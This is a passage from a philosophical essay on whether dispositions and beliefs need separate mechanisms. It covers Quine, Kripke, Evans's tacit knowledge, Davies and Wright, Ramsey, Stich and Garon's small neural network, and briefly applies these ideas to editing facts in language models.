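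Even so, Chomsky called a "complex of dispositions to respond" a pointless construction with no known properties of interest. Shared machinery makes this complaint more persuasive. If one procedure for adding produces 10¹⁶ verdicts, a description of the procedure is shorter and more informative than a list of the verdicts. Quine could agree, since he regards the verdicts as symptoms.

### One state or many acceptances

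Quine faces the argument from a shared basis if he gives up separate mechanisms. If a disposition is its mechanism, and one mechanism underlies both accepting that penguins cannot fly and accepting that seven is more than six, then the two are the same disposition. That looks wrong, because a person could stop accepting one and still accept the other.

Quine identifies a disposition with a *state* of the mechanism, but this may not give each disposition a separate state. One mechanism can be in many states, but it is in only one total state at any moment, and a speaker has all her dispositions at once. We would have to divide that total state into a piece for each disposition, and there may be no suitable way to do that when dispositions share machinery.

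He could also accept the conclusion and say that one state has many descriptions. According to Quine, a word is dispositional only relative to another word. "Soluble" is dispositional relative to "dissolve", and even "red" is dispositional relative to "reflect low visible frequencies". Whether something is a disposition then depends on how we describe it, and "disposed to assent to this sentence" and "disposed to assent to that one" could pick out one state by two of its symptoms. The comparison with diseases supports this only in part. The virus that causes chickenpox can lie dormant in the nerves and cause shingles decades later, and doctors still count these as two diseases even though they know one virus causes both.

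His rough translation of disposition words into logical notation keeps the words apart while allowing a common structure. In English it comes to this:

"x is soluble" means that something with a molecular structure like x's dissolves, and "x is fragile" means that something with a molecular structure like x's breaks.

The two translations differ only in the verb. Both use the same relation of likeness, although Quine adds that other sets of disposition words may need a different one. A sugar lump dissolves in tea and crumbles under a hammer, so its one structure can make both translations true of it. A wine glass satisfies only the second, so the two words do not apply to all the same things. The notation does not require a second structure for the second disposition, although Quine draws no conclusion about mechanisms from this.

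Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, offers a model that distinguishes beliefs more clearly, though he built it to criticise Quine's views on translation. In the model, a speaker has a single *assent mechanism*, which determines her whole pattern of assent. It leads her to assent to "You are standing before the window" while she stands at the window, and to a different sentence if she moves to the desk. The belief that a sentence is true is a set of brain configurations, roughly those in which a speaker with this mechanism would assent to the sentence.

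Suppose there are just three configurations. The first and second make up the belief that it is raining, and the first and third make up the belief that the street is wet. A brain in the first configuration has both beliefs. If it changes to the second, it keeps the belief about the rain and loses the one about the street. The two beliefs are different because they are different sets, even though the first configuration is enough for both. The model also avoids the difficulty that Mumford's property instances had with the warming copper bar, because one configuration replaces another and nothing has to both change and stay the same.

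Verhaegh finds a similar position in Quine's later work, which combines *token physicalism* with *type dualism*. Each particular mental state is a bodily state, but kinds of mental states need not match any biological kinds. Whenever someone thinks about Vienna, for example, they are in a corresponding bodily state, but probably no distinct mechanism is present on those occasions and no others. Kumar (2022), in *On Quine's Philosophy of Mind*, also takes Quine's physicalism to be non-reductive and gives dispositions a central explanatory role in it.

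The difficulty is that the configurations in one of Darmstadter's sets may have nothing in common except that they lead to assent, which is behaviour. We therefore learn hardly more about the brain from attributing such a belief than from Ryle's predictions. This account also fits badly with what Quine says about the vapours. If the lack of a uniform cause shows that the vapours were never a disease, the lack of a distinct mechanism for thinking about Vienna might seem to show that nobody ever thinks about it.

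Quine probably needs something in between, such as a physical likeness among the configurations that explains the assent. One configuration could have several such likenesses to others, just as a blue wooden chair is like blue things in one way and wooden things in another. One mechanism could then support many beliefs, but an attribution would still be false if the behaviour had a different cause each time. Quine would then have to say that instances of thinking about Vienna share some physical feature after all, or else settle for a behavioural account in that case.

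### Sums that nobody could finish

Saul Kripke rejected the first premise of the problem. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he objected to the theory that people's dispositions to use words determine what they mean by them, partly because a finite person has only finitely many dispositions. Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, explain this objection with Kripke's invented function *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57 seems to be adding rather than quadding.

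But the cut-off could come much later, as in a function that agrees with addition until the numbers reach a trillion digits and gives 5 from then on. At one digit per second, reading out a trillion digits takes more than 31,000 years, so no speaker would live long enough to give either answer. Every answer a speaker gives or could ever give fits this function as well as it fits addition.

Kripke objects that it is circular to reply that the speaker would give the sum if she had a better memory and a longer life, and Podlaskowski and Jones agree. There are many ways to idealize a human brain, just as one can treat the Earth as a perfect sphere, as a point or as flat. Perhaps, with unlimited memory, the speaker would add if she kept her carbon-based brain but quadd if she had a silicon one. To decide which of these imaginary speakers shows what she means, we would already have to know that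 she means addition.

They propose leaving the speaker's limits out of the model. A model of the planets' orbits usually leaves out their temperatures. Nobody has to choose among models that assign Mars different false temperatures, because there is only one way to assign it none. A model of a speaker could likewise leave out her memory and lifespan, and she means addition if the speaker in the model is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers.

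It is doubtful, though, whether a speaker in such a model has any dispositions about very long sums. Orbits hardly depend on temperature, but adding depends on memory, because one has to remember the carried digit. A model that omits memory seems to leave open whether she remembers it. Podlaskowski and Jones recognise that ignoring memory altogether may look problematic, but think the approach can be defended. They leave it to scientists to find out which traits are irrelevant to a speaker's competence with a word.

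Simon Blackburn and Neil Tennant, who develops a suggestion by Jon Cogburn, consider smaller tasks instead of imagining better brains. Podlaskowski (2012) illustrates their approach in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* with part of a long sum in which 67 stands above 15. Seven and five make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Six, one and the carried 1 make 8. With ten possible digits in each row and a carry of either 0 or 1, there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn. Someone who knows them and is disposed to move one column to the left and repeat can complete a sum of any length, if she can keep going long enough. According to Blackburn, she means the function whose results she would accept if she repeated her procedures often enough, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often.

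This also illustrates how a finite mechanism could support unlimited dispositions. The 10¹⁶ eight-digit sums would all draw on the same 200 cases and the same habit of moving left. If the speaker forgot what to write when a 7 stands above a 5, she would get stuck on about 8% of those sums and could still do the rest. No single case she could forget would make her fail exactly one sum.

Podlaskowski thinks that two versions of Kripke's problem remain. First, the columns have to be done in order. Someone whose mind wanders could handle any single column and still lose her place, and over a trillion columns everyone would. Second, some tasks do not break down into small ones. The rule for "and" lets us infer the first half of a sentence from the whole, but if the first half has a trillion words, applying the rule means handling all of them. Podlaskowski proposes combining small tasks with models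 that leave out the speaker's limits.

The first of these problems depends on whether losing one's place removes the disposition or only masks it. The same question applies to the scales. If someone put a million tonnes in the right pan, the scales would collapse instead of tipping. Perhaps they are not disposed to tip under that load, or perhaps they are and the collapse prevents them from tipping.

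Here it matters whether Ryle or Quine is right about dispositions. The prediction "if someone asked her for this trillion-digit sum, she would give it" is false. If, as Ryle holds, having a disposition is only a matter of such predictions being true, she does not have this one. Quine can say that she does, because the disposition is a state that her adding machinery is in when she hears the first digit and would still be in at the trillionth if she lived. C. B. Martin and John Heil, whom Podlaskowski cites, similarly argue that a disposition need not be finite just because its owner can manifest it only finitely often.

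MacIntosh (1989), in *Modality, Mechanism and Translational Indeterminacy*, argues that examining the machinery does not settle questions such as what it would do at the trillionth digit. He is responding to Ken Warmbrod's proposal that neural mechanisms determine what people would say in situations that never arise. Suppose every animal with a heart also has a kidney. Then someone who means "creature with a heart" and someone who means "creature with a kidney" will agree about every actual animal. Warmbrod suggests that their brains differ, so they would disagree about an animal with a heart and no kidney.

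MacIntosh replies that this claim about their brains is also a claim about what would happen, and needs support just as the claim about their words did. The actual behavior of a structure and others like it is consistent with its having any number of different dispositions.

Quine's own translation of disposition words is open to a related objection. If a lump counts as soluble because something like it dissolves, a speaker should count as disposed to assent to a sentence because someone like her assents to it. Nobody will ever hear most English sentences, so on this translation nobody is disposed to assent to them. This rules out nearly all of the unlimited dispositions Quine began with.

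MacIntosh's argument probably proves too much. It would count equally against the fragility of a new kind of glass that nobody ever strikes, although engineers routinely make successful predictions about new materials. According to MacIntosh, Warmbrod later conceded that mechanisms are indeterminate too, but maintained that knowing them reduces the uncertainty about what people would say. That is more plausible, because a speaker who switched from adding to answering 5 at the trillionth digit would need a way to count the digits she had passed, and the 200 cases and the habit of moving left do not include one. Someone who understood her adding machinery well enough could check it for such a counter.

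The case against separate mechanisms hardly changes even if Kripke is right that speakers have only finitely many dispositions. Anyone who can add can judge an eight-digit sum in about a minute, and there are at least ten such sums for every connection in her brain. Some of her dispositions must therefore share machinery, but we cannot work out which ones by counting them, and perhaps not from her answers either. She could add by columns or by another method that always gives the same totals, just as rival grammars can fit the same behaviour.

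## A language of a hundred sentences: evidence for shared structure

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asks how anyone could tell which system of rules a speaker has when several systems would produce the same sentences.

Quine imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same strings of words, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn the first, boys at another learn the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Quine says that a rule *fits* behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly. It *guides* behaviour only if it is also one of the causes, which in his view requires the speaker to know the rule and be able to state it. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit native speakers of English, but guide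 none of them.

Chomsky and his followers believed in something between fitting and guiding, where native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. On this view, a grammar can produce all the right sentences and still be the wrong one. Quine illustrates the difficulty with a sentence ABC that one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. For example, "John saw Mary" could divide into "John saw" and "Mary", or into "John" and "saw Mary". Asking native speakers which division is the real one doesn't help, because we don't yet know what the question means. Quine says that for one grammar to be the speaker's own, it has to make some difference to her dispositions to observable behavior, beyond which sentences she accepts.

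### Ten names and ten predicates

Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, proposed such a difference. He was replying to Crispin Wright, who had raised a similar problem about theories of what sentences mean. Evans's example is a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while the predicate F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". Fa is therefore true if and only if John is bald.

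One theory of this language, the list theory, has a hundred axioms, or starting assumptions, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. A second, the word theory, has only 21. Ten specify whom the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates are true of, and the last is a rule of combination: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the person its name stands for. We derive the meaning of Fa from the axiom for a, the axiom for F and the rule.

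The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we cannot choose between them by asking a speaker what each of the hundred sentences means. The argument that a brain has too few parts to have a separate mechanism for every sum its owner could judge does not apply here, because a brain has plenty of room for a hundred mechanisms.

Evans suggests that a speaker "tacitly knows" one of these theories if she has a disposition for each expression to which the theory gives its own axiom. He doesn't think she believes the axioms. A rat that avoids a poisonous food because it once made the rat sick has only a disposition to avoid it. A person who believes the food is poisonous might also keep it from her children, feed it to an enemy or take a little every day to build up resistance. A speaker's tacit knowledge about the name a is like the rat's disposition, because she uses that knowledge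 only to speak and understand the language.

Evans's argument depends on a "full-blooded" sense of "disposition". In this sense, if someone is disposed to do something in certain circumstances, a single state of that person helps to explain all the occasions on which she does it. A speaker who tacitly knows the list theory has a hundred such states, each of which explains her response to one sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows the word theory has twenty. Two of them help to explain her response to any given sentence, and each helps to explain her responses to ten.

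Whether this speaker has a discrete mechanism for each disposition therefore depends on which dispositions we count. She has a separate state for each of her twenty word dispositions, but her hundred dispositions to judge whole sentences share those states. Attributing a disposition in Evans's full-blooded sense is partly a guess about internal states, as it is on Quine's view. A speaker with ten unrelated states for the ten sentences that contain *a* would have no such disposition for the word *a*, even if she understood all ten sentences.

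### Learning and losing sentences

Evans thinks we could decide between the theories if we had a causal explanation of understanding, presumably from neurophysiology. But we can get good evidence without one by watching how a speaker's understanding changes.

Suppose she has mastered five names and five predicates, F to J, and so understands 25 sentences. She then hears Ff and Gf, which contain a sixth name, f, in circumstances that make their meanings clear. If she has a state for each word, she already has the states for H, I and J, and the two lessons may give her one for f. She should then understand Hf, If and Jf without having heard them, which brings her total to 30. If she has a state for each sentence, there is no reason to expect the lessons to take her past 27.

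Evans concedes that success with Hf would not refute the list theory outright, because that theory also has an axiom for Hf and she might somehow have acquired the matching state at the same time. But that would be a remarkable coincidence. If she acquired three of the 73 untaught sentences at random, the chance that they would be Hf, If and Jf is 1 in 62,196.

Even so, learning is better evidence of how she came to understand a sentence than of how she understands it now. She might work out what Hf means from its words and then store the meaning of the whole sentence, just as the clerk worked out ten thousand sums and wrote down the results. Evans's other kind of evidence, the loss of understanding, helps test this possibility.

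If an injury destroys her state for a, she loses all ten sentences about John. If it also destroys her state for F, she loses nine more, because Fa was already among the ten. She still understands the sentences she can make from the remaining names and predicates, so their number is always a product such as 9 × 10 = 90 or 9 × 9 = 81. Losing words could never leave her with between 91 and 99 sentences. A speaker with a hundred separate states could lose just one sentence, and if she lost ten, there would be no reason for them all to contain the same name.

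Shared states also make it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a small experiment. Fa and Ga both depend on the state for a, but damaging the state for F removes Fa and leaves Ga. Any two of the hundred sentences can be separated this way, because they differ in at least one word. But damaging the state for a word never removes just one sentence. Someone who tested only Fa and Ga might conclude that each sentence had its own mechanism, and would have to test the other sentences with F to discover the mistake.

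Evans's tests largely meet Quine's demand. The list theory and the word theory predict the same speech from the speaker today, but different speech after a lesson or an injury. Whether her dispositions share a state is therefore an empirical question. Changes in her behaviour can help to answer it, although her behaviour at any one time cannot settle it.

### Revising a word

The pattern of sentences a speaker loses can mislead us too. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in a 1987 article, imagined a speaker who would pass the test without having a state for each word. As the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes the case, she stores the meanings of all hundred sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient feed the cells, and a cell that runs out of nutrients loses its contents. We can imagine that one nutrient reaches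 the cells along the rows, with one row for each name, and the other along the columns, with one column for each predicate. If the supply to the row for the name *a* fails, she forgets all ten sentences about John, so her losses are grouped by word even though she stored each sentence's meaning separately.

Davies thinks the problem is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore adds evidence about how a speaker revises what she knows. Suppose everyone starts using the name a for Jack instead of John, and someone corrects her about Fa. If she has one state for a, changing it also changes how she understands the other nine sentences that contain the name. If she has the grid, correcting the cell for Fa leaves nine cells that are still about John. Cutting off a nutrient can erase the information in that row, but it cannot replace John with Jack.

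*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why revision could not have an equivalent of the nutrients. We could add a copying device to the grid. When a cell changes from John to Jack, the device would make the same change throughout the row. The speaker would then revise ten sentences after one correction, although each answer would still come from its own cell.

However, this device is a shared mechanism that uses the information in the cells. It updates the answers but does not produce them. Joint revision is therefore good evidence of a shared mechanism, but weaker evidence that the speaker uses it when she answers. To find out, one would have to look inside her or switch the device off and see whether she could still answer. The same caution applies when further training a language model on one behaviour also changes others.

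### Wright's objections and the mirror constraint

In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but asks why it should lead anyone to adopt the word theory. We could keep the list theory and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This addition would describe brains without specifying whom *a* stands for.

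The objection matters much less to the question of how many mechanisms there are than to whether the shared state has a meaning, because Wright's supplemented list already includes the claim that the ten sentences share a state. Wright also objects that the structure Evans describes might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the forms of words. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replies that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if we accept it only on condition that it yields the right meanings for sentences.

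Wright also finds Evans's definitions circular. Evans defines tacit knowledge that the name a stands for John as a disposition to correctly judge sentences containing that name, given tacit knowledge of the predicates. He defines tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, given tacit knowledge of the names. Wright compares this to explaining a metal's ductility by how it behaves when it has certain other dispositions, then explaining those dispositions by how it behaves when it is ductile.

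Evans admits that the dispositions are "interdefined", but this need not be a serious problem. A key is disposed to open a certain lock and the lock is disposed to open with that key, and neither can manifest its disposition without the other. We can similarly describe the speaker's twenty states together, without first defining any one of them. This description is specific enough that it could be false, since it requires that there be twenty states, that each sentence depend on two of them, and that each state contribute to the ten sentences containing its word.

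Wright also objects that theorists of meaning have not used the data they would need if Evans were right, data on which sentences learners understand next and which ones patients lose together. They have relied on speakers' intuitions about meaning and on grammatical categories that come more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege. Wright allows that this may only show that theorists have not taken Evans's account seriously. If so, an elegant theory of a language gives us little reason to believe that its speakers have corresponding states.

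His sharpest objection is that the word theory has 21 axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. The axiom without a matching state is the rule of combination. On Evans's definitions, anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands their combinations, so the rule seems to correspond to no further state in the speaker. Yet the theory could not assign a meaning to any sentence without it.

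In Davies's version of the account, the *mirror constraint* requires the causes of a speaker's understanding to have the same pattern as the derivations in the theory. If the derivations of several sentences use the same axiom, a common state must help explain why she understands them. In the word theory, the derivations of Fa and Ga share the axiom for a and the rule of combination, while those of Fa and Gb share only the rule. Since every derivation uses the rule, the word theory is true of a speaker only if, besides the twenty states for words, something in her helps explain her understanding of all hundred sentences.

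She may have no such thing. Davies considers a theory with 20 axioms, which builds the rule into the axioms for the predicates. Its axiom for F says that a sentence made of F and a name is true if and only if the person named is bald. In this theory, the derivations of Fa and Gb share no axiom. In the title of the article, Davies asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter, meaning the difference between 20 axioms and 21.

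Davies uses revision to distinguish these two theories as well. Suppose the community starts using all its sentences to talk about the past, so that Fa comes to mean that John was bald. A speaker with a general rule of combination can revise all hundred sentences by changing that rule once, whereas a speaker who has the rule only as part of each predicate must make ten changes, each affecting ten sentences. One lesson about Fa would not distinguish the two speakers, because either might suppose that only F had changed. But if a speaker had lessons about both F and G and then also revised the eighty sentences with other predicates, she would probably have the general rule, although she might be guessing by analogy.

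Wright prefers a looser connection between axioms and states. He compares speakers to homing pigeons, which find their way back from places they have never been. We could try to explain this by writing a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into directions home, and then finding out how pigeons embody it, without having to say that they know the program. Wright says that the states that embody the program's axioms need not each underlie a distinct disposition, and that there is no reason in advance to expect one state per axiom.

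In *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Miller argues that this proposal presupposes the account of Evans and Davies. He has a point, because many programs would send a pigeon home by the same routes, just as many grammars would produce the same English sentences. Something has to make it true that the pigeon embodies one program rather than another, and the obvious candidate is that the pigeon's behaviour has shared causes where the program has shared steps. This is compatible with Wright's point about numbers, since one state could correspond to two axioms, but damage to that state should then affect everything that depends on either axiom.

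### The test on a language model

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's ideas to language models. A model that completes many prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" may do so because the prompts all engage a mechanism that helps produce every one of these answers, which Davies calls a *causal common factor*. Or it may have memorised each prompt with its answer. Changing a common factor should change all the answers, while changing one memorised pair should change only that pair's answer.

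Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have common factors of this kind if they spread each representation over many units. In such a network, the pattern of activation for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that they activate the same mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Modern language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity can lead the models to process the words in the same way.

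As evidence, Budding describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Its answers to other prompts changed to match, and one put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. She calls such evidence preliminary. The result resembles the correction about Fa that changes nine other sentences, and it counts against the idea that the model had simply memorised an answer to each prompt. But the edit might have added a new influence that overrides several separate associations, like the catch on the thermostat, instead of changing one association that the answers already shared.

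## A small network that stores many propositions in the same weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a more drastic conclusion about neural networks than Davies did. They argued that if human memory works like the small network they built, there are no beliefs. *Connectionism* is the project of explaining thought with artificial neural networks, and *eliminativism* about beliefs is the view that there are none. Stich had already linked the two in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

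Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that memory works this way. Someone who thinks people obviously have beliefs can accept their whole argument and conclude that the network is a bad model of memory.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Their Network A has 16 input units and one output unit, with four hidden units between them. Each proposition is presented as a pattern of 1s and 0s across the input units. The first eight units encode the subject and the other eight encode the predicate.

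| Word | Input units switched on |
|---|---|
| dogs | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| cats | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| fish | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| fur | 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| paws | 11, 12, 15, 16 |
| fleas | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| legs | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| scales | 11, 12 |
| fins | 13, 14 |
| gills | 15, 16 |

Ramsey and colleagues used backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, to train the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network has 16 × 4 = 64 weights from the input units to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the output unit. The four hidden units and the output unit each have a *bias*, a number that the unit adds to its sum whatever the input. The network therefore stores its sixteen answers in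 64 + 4 + 5 = 73 numbers.

The network needs hidden units to give these answers. Without them, each word would add a fixed amount to the output unit's sum, whatever the other word was. "Fish have scales" is true and "Dogs have scales" is false, so "fish" would have to add more than "dogs". But "Dogs have legs" is true and "Fish have legs" is false, which requires the opposite. Hidden units solve this problem by making the effect of one word depend on the other.

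Every weight that contributes to the network's answer for any of the sixteen propositions contributes to its answers for at least five. Units 1 and 2 are on for all sixteen, so the weights from these units contribute to every answer. The weights from units 7 and 8 contribute only to answers about dogs, but six of the propositions are about dogs.

Because the propositions share weights, the network can also answer questions it was not trained on. It correctly gave a high output for "Cats have legs" and a low one for "Cats have scales". Similarly, Evans's speaker understands Hf without being taught it if she already has states for its two words. But the network has no single state for "legs", since "legs" uses the same four input units as "scales" and "fins" together.

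### Adding a seventeenth proposition

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on those sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". They found many differences between the weights throughout the two networks, but could not identify any of them as representing the new proposition.

Backpropagation tends to spread changes across many weights. Suppose Network A takes one training step on "Fish have eggs", which switches on units 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 13. The algorithm changes a weight only if its input is nonzero, so it can change the 7 × 4 = 28 weights from these units, along with the four weights into the output unit and all five biases. That makes 37 of the network's 73 weights and biases, and most of them also help with other propositions. If the step raises a weight from unit 1, for example, it raises a hidden unit's sum for all sixteen propositions. Further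 training then has to correct any answers this disturbs, and it may change the remaining weights too.

But adding the new proposition does not require such widespread changes. Units 9 and 10 are off for all sixteen original propositions, so an engineer could add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by changing only the four weights from unit 9. She could choose them so that each hidden unit receives the same total as it does for "Fish have fins". The output would then be the same as for "Fish have fins", above 0.9, and the other sixteen answers would not change. This works only because "eggs" happens to use two idle units, but it still shows that the comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would probably differ throughout as well.

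### The argument

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the common-sense view that beliefs are functionally discrete states, have meanings, and help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

Two of their examples illustrate what "discrete" means. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. We find this easy to understand, even though nobody could have the belief about the keys without many other beliefs about cars and refrigerators. In the second, Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it at her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of belief and desire could have caused her to go to the office. On the common-sense view, it is possible that only the second pair did, and that the first would have been enough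 if she had not wanted to see her assistant.

Henry's case concerns how we store beliefs, while Alice's concerns what they do on a particular occasion. A system could have discrete storage without discrete causal work, or the reverse. An official can remove one paper ballot without touching the rest, but an election count always uses all the ballots. Conversely, someone who has never memorised 17 × 6 can work it out, write down 102 and use that number to pay a bill. The written number determines how much she pays, although she had only a general method of multiplying stored in her memory.

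The argument runs as follows:

1. Common-sense psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
2. Networks like Network A have no states that meet its conditions.
3. So if human memory is a network of this kind, people have no such states.
4. If people have nothing sufficiently like the beliefs that common sense describes, there are no beliefs.
5. So if human memory is a network of this kind, there are no beliefs.

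The second premise applies only to networks that spread their information widely over the weights and whose hidden units do not stand for particular things. The network must also model memory at the psychological level. If it merely implemented some other system, as electronic circuits implement a word processor, the beliefs might belong to that other system.

Ramsey and colleagues contrast Network A with an older type of model, in which each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the rest of the memory. One can also tell which nodes a search activated, and a search might end without reaching "Cats have paws". They say that in Network A it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a role in an answer.

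Ramsey and colleagues support the fourth premise by comparing cases from the history of science. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and when a better theory contained nothing like it, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which case a new theory resembles is "a judgment call".

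Some critics doubted that such networks could be serious models of memory. Ramsey and colleagues attribute to Dennett, among others, the worry that nobody could train a network on a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. Language models, whose weights are also set by backpropagation, have since answered questions about far more facts than that. Critics also pointed out that one can tell Henry where the keys are, whereas Network A would need retraining. If a user tells a language model something, it can use the information later in that conversation without any change to its weights. But the information is then in the text and the activations, and the model no longer has it once the conversation is over.

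### Does common sense require discrete beliefs?

Dennett rejects the first premise. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes him as saying that any object whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer, "whatever its innards". On this view, no discovery about weights could show that people lack beliefs. Anyone who thinks that believing something consists in having suitable dispositions can reply similarly.

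John Heil and Frances Egan reject the premise without going so far. Heil denies that ordinary talk about beliefs commits us to the discrete states that Ramsey and colleagues look for. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, offers a "minimalist" reading of common-sense psychology, on which it implies that behaviour has inner causes but implies little about how they are organised. A minimalist can say that Alice's beliefs helped cause her to go to the office, and leave scientists to find out whether those beliefs are separate parts of her brain.

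There is a similar dispute about concepts. Davies, in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, argues that our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers is in tension with connectionism. On Stich's account, Davies thinks that when we say someone has a concept, we imply that the same mechanism is at work whenever she uses it. The philosopher Andy Clark replies that having a concept is an overall skill, which may depend on several subskills with nothing in common except our interest in them. On this view, someone could have the concept of a dog even if she recognised dogs by one mechanism and reasoned about them by another.

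Stich admits that he and nearly everyone else in the debate had been guessing what ordinary people think. He points out that psychologists were surprised when they tested what people believe about moving objects, and concludes that philosophers need evidence here too.

The examples do not support the premise equally well. When we say that Henry forgot only where his keys were, we mean that he still remembers everything else, and we can be right about that without knowing how his brain stores beliefs. Using Evans's distinctions, we can say that Henry's case requires his belief to be separable from his other beliefs, but not to have its own mechanism. Alice's case is harder to explain away, because we say that she went to the office for one of her reasons and not the other. If she had both reasons throughout, something must make it true that only one of them caused her to go.

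### Looking for discrete storage

Ramsey and colleagues consider the possibility that Network A stores its propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone looking at those addresses might not be able to find it. But a programmer who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a hidden code in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they say it is up to their critics to show that one is likely.

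The word processor spreads each sentence over many addresses, but no address holds parts of two sentences at once. In Network A, the same weight helps to store many propositions. Connectionists call this *superpositional* storage, which is related to the superposition of features in a layer's activations but concerns the weights. In an abstract that appears among the citations of Stich and Warfield's reply to Clark and Smolensky, Haybron (2000) argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected items of stored information comes from superposition, not distribution. That seems right. If someone tore a letter into ten pieces and put each in its own envelope, the letter would be distributed but still easy to remove. It would be much harder to remove if someone had written nine other letters over it on the same paper.

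We can change one answer at a time even with superposition. Suppose we want Network A to stop giving a high output for "Fish have gills" but keep its other fifteen answers. If we change the weights only slightly, the effects on each answer roughly add up, so keeping fifteen answers fixed imposes about fifteen conditions on 73 numbers. This usually leaves enough freedom to shift the sixteenth answer, and we can repeat this in small steps. The required change might involve nearly every weight and alter the network's answers to propositions outside the training set. But Network A could "forget" one of its sixteen propositions much as Henry forgets where his keys are, although no part of it stores that proposition alone.

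The network therefore probably meets the requirement drawn from Henry's case. If "functionally discrete" only means that we can remove one item and keep the rest, the second premise is doubtful. If it means that each item has its own part of the network, the premise is true, but Henry's case gives us no reason to think that common sense requires such parts.

Other critics looked for beliefs in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, which we can call the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while holding countless other beliefs. Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while it is receiving that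 input.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The disposition lasts even when the network is not producing the pattern, and a network can have many dispositions at once. Ramsey and colleagues accept all this, but they object that the dispositional state behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the state behind another, so the dispositions cannot act as separate causes, as beliefs do.

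In this reply, Ramsey and colleagues concede that Network A has many lasting dispositions without a separate mechanism for each. They deny only that these dispositions are beliefs. But "inseparable" is too strong. Although the dispositions share nearly all their weights, as the copper bar's conductivities share its electrons, it is usually possible to change one without changing the others.

In common-sense terms, the people who believe that dogs have fur are a natural group that we can generalise about. Networks A and B would both belong to this group, as would any number of others. In a further point that they credit to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks share no feature that connectionist theory could describe, which makes the group "a chaotically disjunctive set". Smolensky argued in response that networks do have features that correspond to beliefs.

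We can at least describe geometrically what the networks have in common. Each way of setting the 73 numbers in Network A is a point in a 73-dimensional space. The settings that give an output above 0.9 for "Dogs have fur" form a region of that space, and those that do so for "Cats have fur" form another. Network A lies where these regions overlap. Training on a new proposition moves the network into that proposition's region without taking it out of the others. One setting of the weights can therefore count as many beliefs, much as one of Darmstadter's brain configurations can belong to several sets. This description has the same weakness as his, because we pick out each region by the answers its settings produce. We also can't tell from the region whether the network used its information about cats when it answered a question about dogs.

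### Which belief did the work?

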